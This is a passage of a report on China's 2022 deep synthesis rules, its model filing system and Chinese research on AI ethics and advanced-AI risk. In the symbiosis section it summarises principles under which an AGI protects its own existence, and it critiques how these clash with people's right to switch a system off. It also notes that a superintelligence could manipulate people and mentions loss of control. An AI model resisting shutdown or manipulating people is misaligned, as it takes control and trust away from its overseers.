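Companies were already filtering prompts before Article 10 took effect. In late August 2022, Baidu released a demo of ERNIE-ViLG, a 10-billion-parameter model that makes images from Chinese text. MIT Technology Review tested the demo for *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* (2022) and found that it would not make images of Tiananmen Square. It also refused the names of Xi Jinping and Mao Zedong, the word "revolution", and "climb walls", a phrase for getting around China's internet controls. It accepted "democracy" and "government" on their own but blocked "democracy Middle East" and "British government".

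The filter also blocked the name of Baidu's founder, Robin Li, which the government probably had not ordered. Chinese social media companies usually build their lists of sensitive words from official orders and their own decisions, and Baidu had probably done the same. At first, users saw a message that the demo had found "sensitive words". By 12 September, they saw only that their input did not meet the relevant rules. Baidu had not published a moderation policy and declined to comment.

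American image generators also had filters. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 refused to generate sexual content or the faces of public figures. Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, which hosted the Baidu demo, suggested that developers explain whether they block something because the law requires it or because they think it is wrong. Article 8 of the final provisions helps slightly by requiring providers to publish their management rules, but they can still keep the word lists secret.

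### A chatbot answers a question

The deep synthesis rules would have covered a chatbot that a company in China opened to the public in late January 2023. Article 23 lists "question-and-answer dialogues" among the technologies that count as deep synthesis, and Article 17 lists "smart dialogue" among the services that may need a visible label. Both phrases were already in the January 2022 draft, ten months before ChatGPT was released.

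The company would therefore have to screen both the question, which might touch on social stability, and the answer. If the chatbot wrongly said that the bank had collapsed and the user spread this claim, Article 11 would require the company to correct the rumour and report it. The company would also have to file with the registry and complete a security assessment, because a chatbot open to everyone can plausibly influence public opinion. If it rented the model from another firm, that firm would have to file too.

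The labels fit chatbots less well because the user already knows a machine is answering. A label matters mainly when somebody copies the answer elsewhere, and a few sentences of plain text easily lose both the label and any hidden mark. Sheehan reports that CAC officials judged the new provisions insufficient after ChatGPT appeared. The drafters had designed them around deepfakes and had not planned for systems that could do so many different things with text.

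The provisions exclude services that run offline, as well as in-house models. They set no threshold for a model's size or abilities, and they don't require developers to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or whether it might resist being shut down. If a chatbot gave a user instructions for a weapon, the ban on illegal information would presumably apply, and the provider would have to block the answer. But the provider could do that without learning what else the model could do. Article 7 does call for "safe and controllable" safeguards, as part of a provider's responsibility for information security.

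### What China built on the rules

The CAC published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. They would have required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. The final version in July was much less restrictive. It required providers of influential services to file under the existing procedure in the recommendation rules.

By 2024, the procedure had changed a great deal. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who guided companies through it that year. They described two parallel systems. The original algorithm filing was largely a formality. Public chatbots and image generators also had to go through a second filing, in which the company gave officials test accounts before launch and adjusted the model until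 the officials were satisfied. The lawyers expected the tests to focus mainly on content security.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who say that many firms merely register their assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan says that regulators withhold acceptance until they consider a model safe enough. For public chatbots, the interviews support Sheehan. If officials do not accept a model, the company can revise it and try again, but officials can keep it off the market in the meantime. Bit Wise points out that a government could later use this power against frontier risks as well.

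Separate labelling rules, in effect since 1 September 2025, develop the two kinds of mark from 2022, with visible labels for people and hidden ones in a file's metadata. They also rely on the filing requirement from the recommendation rules, according to *algorithmic recommendation provisions*, a guide by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. The two 2022 texts remain in force. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), places them at the start of a series that now extends to measures on AI that imitates human companions.

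The registry has grown from its first 30 entries to 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry*. Fewer services have passed the more demanding filing. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration also counts 955 applications that use an already filed model and need only register locally. Three of the services added in September and October run on phones, so the filing requirement now covers at least some of the on-device AI that the 2022 provisions may have missed.

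According to WIRED's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, companies send local offices a filing that explains how the product avoids a set list of risks, and the offices pass it to the central CAC for the final decision. On 9 November 2026, the CAC replaced the original algorithm filing system with a single one for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services, according to IT Home's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026).

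## Who in China was studying AI ethics and the dangers of advanced AI?

A small number of Chinese scientists worried that very capable AI might escape human control, whereas the CAC's rules dealt with what people might do with AI-generated content. One of these scientists had written about such AI as early as 2015, and several advised the government. But most Chinese research on AI ethics in 2022 concerned more immediate matters, such as offensive chatbots, climate change and cooperation with foreign scholars.

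### Zeng Yi's centres

Zeng Yi, who wrote commentaries on both of the 2022 ethics documents, was probably the most prolific of these academics. He researches AI modelled on the brain and directs the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. By December 2022 he also directed the Center for Long-term AI, according to an event notice for *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance*, a workshop of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University.

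In 2019 Zeng led the drafting of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the fifteen principles on 25 May that year, and Tsinghua University, Peking University and several state institutes endorsed them. Most are general requests to researchers and users, but one calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". The last calls for continuous research into the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a human can, and of superintelligence, which would surpass humans in every respect. The government documents of 2021 and 2022 contain nothing as explicit about these risks.

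Zeng returned to the subject in a talk in April 2021. According to IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, he was concerned about the lack of long-term preparation for AGI and superintelligence, because societies were not ready to interact with such systems even if they became feasible within decades.

His public work in 2022 was mostly about other things. In June he told a China Daily event that only about 1% of the English-language scientific literature on AI related directly to the UN's sustainable development goals, a set of 17 targets for 2030. Much of the benefit had gone to health and education, which offer strong financial incentives, while marine life and life on land had received little attention (Zhang (2022), in *Analyst seeks bigger role for AI in development*). His team started a project on AI and climate change that year, and in September it published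 *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2022). Draft principles on military AI and a paper on the metaverse followed within months.

On 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release, Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chaired their third annual workshop on cooperation between cultures, according to CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023). The series built on *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), which the two had written with others. The paper argues that countries can often agree on practical questions even when they disagree about abstract values, and recommends translating key documents and exchanging researchers.

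The speakers in 2022 included a Brazilian diplomat, the head of Russia's commission on AI ethics and a UNESCO official from Malaysia. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023) lists five questions for the panel. One was about which "risky fields" in AI needed special attention, and the others were about shared values, national priorities and inclusive networks. None of the five mentioned AGI, although Ó hÉigeartaigh had been the founding executive director of a centre that studies existential risk.

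### Living with superintelligence

Zeng gives his fullest account of advanced AI in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023), which he wrote with two colleagues at the Center for Long-term AI. The centre posted it on 29 January 2023, but the idea of symbiosis is older. The 2019 principles mention "Optimizing Symbiosis", and the same phrase appears in slides by Zeng (2020) that contrast views of AI as a tool, a partner or an enemy.

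The 2023 text treats AGI and superintelligence as living beings. They would share a society with at least seven other forms of life, including digital copies of people and artificial plants. An AGI must not harm humans or stand by while they come to harm, and it must obey the law. In return, humans should respect its privacy and dignity, and should not threaten the survival of AGI as a group for their own benefit unless AGI poses an extreme risk to human existence. AI systems would also help write the laws.

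Zeng and his colleagues are optimistic because superintelligence, by definition, would exceed humans in every cognitive ability, which they think would probably include empathy and altruism. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a system could be very good at working out what people feel without caring about them, and could use that skill to manipulate them. Zeng and his colleagues do want developers to build in empathy and altruism, but they don't explain how to do so or how anyone could check the result.

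Under the symbiosis principles, an AGI should also protect its own existence unless this endangers others or a legal decision requires its end. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 Norms, to which Zeng also contributed and under which people may stop an AI system at any time. A court could presumably order a shutdown under the symbiosis principles, but an engineer who wanted to switch a system off to fix a fault might have more difficulty.

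### Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and Concordia AI

Two centres at Tsinghua University connected AI researchers with officials. Xue Lan, who chaired the expert committee behind the 2021 Norms, runs the Institute for AI International Governance. According to Concordia AI, the institute organised an annual forum on AI governance that began in 2020 with support from UN agencies. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles that included safety (or security) and controllability.

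Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China. A few worried professors there may therefore influence policy more than the same number would elsewhere.

Companies, universities and research institutes founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute, in November 2018. It trained the Wudao series of large language models and had an ethics centre, which Zeng once directed, according to a profile from Tsinghua CISS. Huang Tiejun, the academy's dean, was among the first Chinese scientists to write about superintelligence.

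Concordia AI describes itself in *AI Safety in China #1* as a Beijing social enterprise that specialises in AI safety and is independent of the government. In 2023 it began to publish reports that made it a main source for foreigners on Chinese AI safety, but it was much less well known in 2022.

### Technical work on chatbots and robots

The Chinese safety research most relevant to chatbots came from Huang Minlie's group at Tsinghua. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied replies that are harmless by themselves but unsafe in context. For example, "Good idea" is a dangerous reply to someone who proposes to stop taking their medicine, but a filter that checks only the reply would miss it. The paper's categories of unsafe reply include insulting the user, ignoring a danger to the user, giving expert advice without being qualified, agreeing with a toxic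 remark and expressing a biased opinion.

The team then collected about 11,000 English examples, each with a context and a reply. Existing safety tools did badly on these, so the team trained its own classifier and used it to test popular dialogue models, which still showed worrying problems.

In *COLD*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), from the same group, addressed a shortage of Chinese data on offensive language by labelling 37,480 social media comments about race, gender and region as offensive or not. A detector they trained on the comments was about 81% accurate. Chinese language models produced offensive text to varying degrees, and even prompts that argued against prejudice could trigger it.

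Both papers would have helped a company that had to screen a chatbot's answers. But neither paper's test measured dangerous abilities, so a model could pass both and still be able to help someone attack a computer network.

In July 2022 Science Robotics published *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment*, by Yuan, Gao and colleagues at American and Chinese institutions. Its senior author, Zhu Song-Chun, had moved from the University of California, Los Angeles, to Beijing in 2020. In the team's game, simulated robot scouts look for a safe route across dangerous ground. The robots aren't told how the user prioritizes goals such as saving time, exploring the area and collecting resources. They propose actions and explain them, then use the user's acceptances and rejections to revise their estimate of those priorities. In experiments with volunteers, the robots and users reached a shared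 understanding before the game ended.

This addresses a real part of the alignment problem, which is how a machine can learn what a person wants when nobody has written it down. The game made the task easier because the list of possible goals was short and fixed, and the robots had no aims of their own that could give them a reason to deceive the user.

CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* reports that the Chinese government sponsors research to give AI "values", partly for safety and partly so that advanced AI reflects the needs of the people and the state. Those needs can differ, which raises the further problem of whose values a system should learn.

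### The 2021 paper on strong AI

The best evidence that influential Chinese scientists took the risks of advanced AI seriously before ChatGPT is a paper by seven researchers, including Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identifies three sources of danger: people may be unable to interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware may be unreliable, and the system may develop an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. The researchers propose assessing an AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour. They also say developers should strictly limit its basic values during research and give it human values when they put it to use.

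*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* discusses AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and warns that without adequate countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) draws attention to this passage. The argument was already familiar abroad, and *Technical Countermeasures* cites two well-known books on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*.

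The paper matters mostly because of who wrote it and who paid for it. Gao sat on several high-level advisory bodies and is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership group. The money came from a Chinese Academy of Engineering advisory project on a strategy for AI security and self-reliance.

The paper is poor as a technical plan. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, describes much of it as unclear. For example, the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give an AGI human values. In the next paragraph, it calls this extremely difficult and suggests that only a simulation of the whole brain would work. It also uses "consciousness" both for something developers should build and for what makes AGI dangerous. These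 criticisms are fair, but they do not weaken the paper as evidence that people with access to the leadership knew the argument for catastrophic risk.

In 2015, Huang wrote that there was no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" and predicted that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans. He was hopeful about the result, but said it was still unclear whether humanity would meet "angels or devils".

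Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, was more concerned with existing systems. In a speech at the 2022 internet conference in Wuzhen, he said people had expected to lose control of machines only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of fairly simple ones. He meant that neural networks are hard to steer and explain. He considered fraud with deepfakes a serious present danger and dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to make weapons. Zhang was also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he had some commercial interest in the subject.

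### What a survey found in 2021

Ordinary researchers also expressed worry when surveyed. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports on an online questionnaire that ran from May to July 2021 and received 1,032 valid responses. About 29% of respondents worked in AI, and 63 respondents held honours from leading Chinese AI and computing bodies. The survey used "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence.

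| Opinion | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| It poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them thought that strong AI endangered human existence and that someone should build it anyway. These views can be consistent because the survey did not ask how large the risk was, so a person who put it at 1% could have given the same answer as one who put it at 90%. In the free-text answers on risk, people mentioned loss of control most often, and many worried about unemployment and inequality.

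Most respondents also thought the danger was far off. Among those with honours, about 21% expected autonomous AI to reach at most the level of a fruit fly by 2030, and under 5% expected it to reach the human level. Zeng and Sun infer that Chinese researchers expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones did, but the comparison is unreliable because the 89% who expected it at some point include everyone who chose "after 2120", while the foreign survey they cite gives a specific year, 2109.

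The sample is also a weakness, because the researchers circulated the questionnaire on WeChat and people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to fill it in. The results therefore cannot show what the Chinese public or the whole research community believed, but several hundred educated people in China did accept the idea of existential risk from AI well before ChatGPT.

### How much discussion there was

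Few people in China discussed the dangers of advanced AI at length before 2023. Neither of the two leading AI conferences, in Beijing and Shanghai, had held a dedicated discussion of frontier risk. Sheehan describes extreme risks as "on the margins" of both technical and policy debate at the time. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* that discussion of frontier safety "really took off" in 2023.

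Paper counts cannot show how large the change was. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of 6 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month in the next six. The count starts after ChatGPT's release and includes only research on large models or on AI for science, so it would miss much of the earlier work on smaller systems even if it were extended back to 2022.

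Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, disagree slightly about how far concern about advanced AI had reached into government. Singer and colleagues trace the concern to technical experts in the late 2010s and say its first significant appearance in policy was the clause on human control in the 2021 Norms. They think policymakers "clearly saw" risks from powerful future systems but seemed to treat content security as the immediate priority. Sheehan is more cautious, because the non-binding Norms did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. When senior leaders called for "controllable" AI, the context suggested they meant national control over the technology.

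Sheehan's reading fits the evidence better, because one clause from an expert committee is weak support for what policymakers in general believed. The national cybersecurity standards committee had warned earlier, in its 2019 white paper, that autonomy in algorithms might lead to "self-improvement". But specialists wrote that paper too, and it did not produce a rule.

Several of these scientists later became much better known for their warnings. Their later views are easy to mistake for the ones they held in 2022, so the table separates the two periods.

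| Scientist | By the end of 2022 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Wrote on a "superbrain" (2015) and co-wrote the paper on AGI risks (2021) | Signed an open letter for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4 (2023) |
| Gao Wen | Co-wrote the paper on AGI risks (2021) | Described AGI as a distant possibility (2024) |
| Zeng Yi | Called for research on AGI risks (2019) and more preparation (2021) | Signed a statement on the risk of extinction (2023) |
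| Xue Lan | Chaired the committee behind the 2021 Norms | Co-wrote a paper on extreme AI risks (2023) |
| Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist | Referred to safety in talks from about 2020 | Warned that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing (2024) |

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement, which listed the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association would test models in China.

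Officials now discuss the danger more directly, though some of their advisers do not treat it as urgent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of combining AI with biology.
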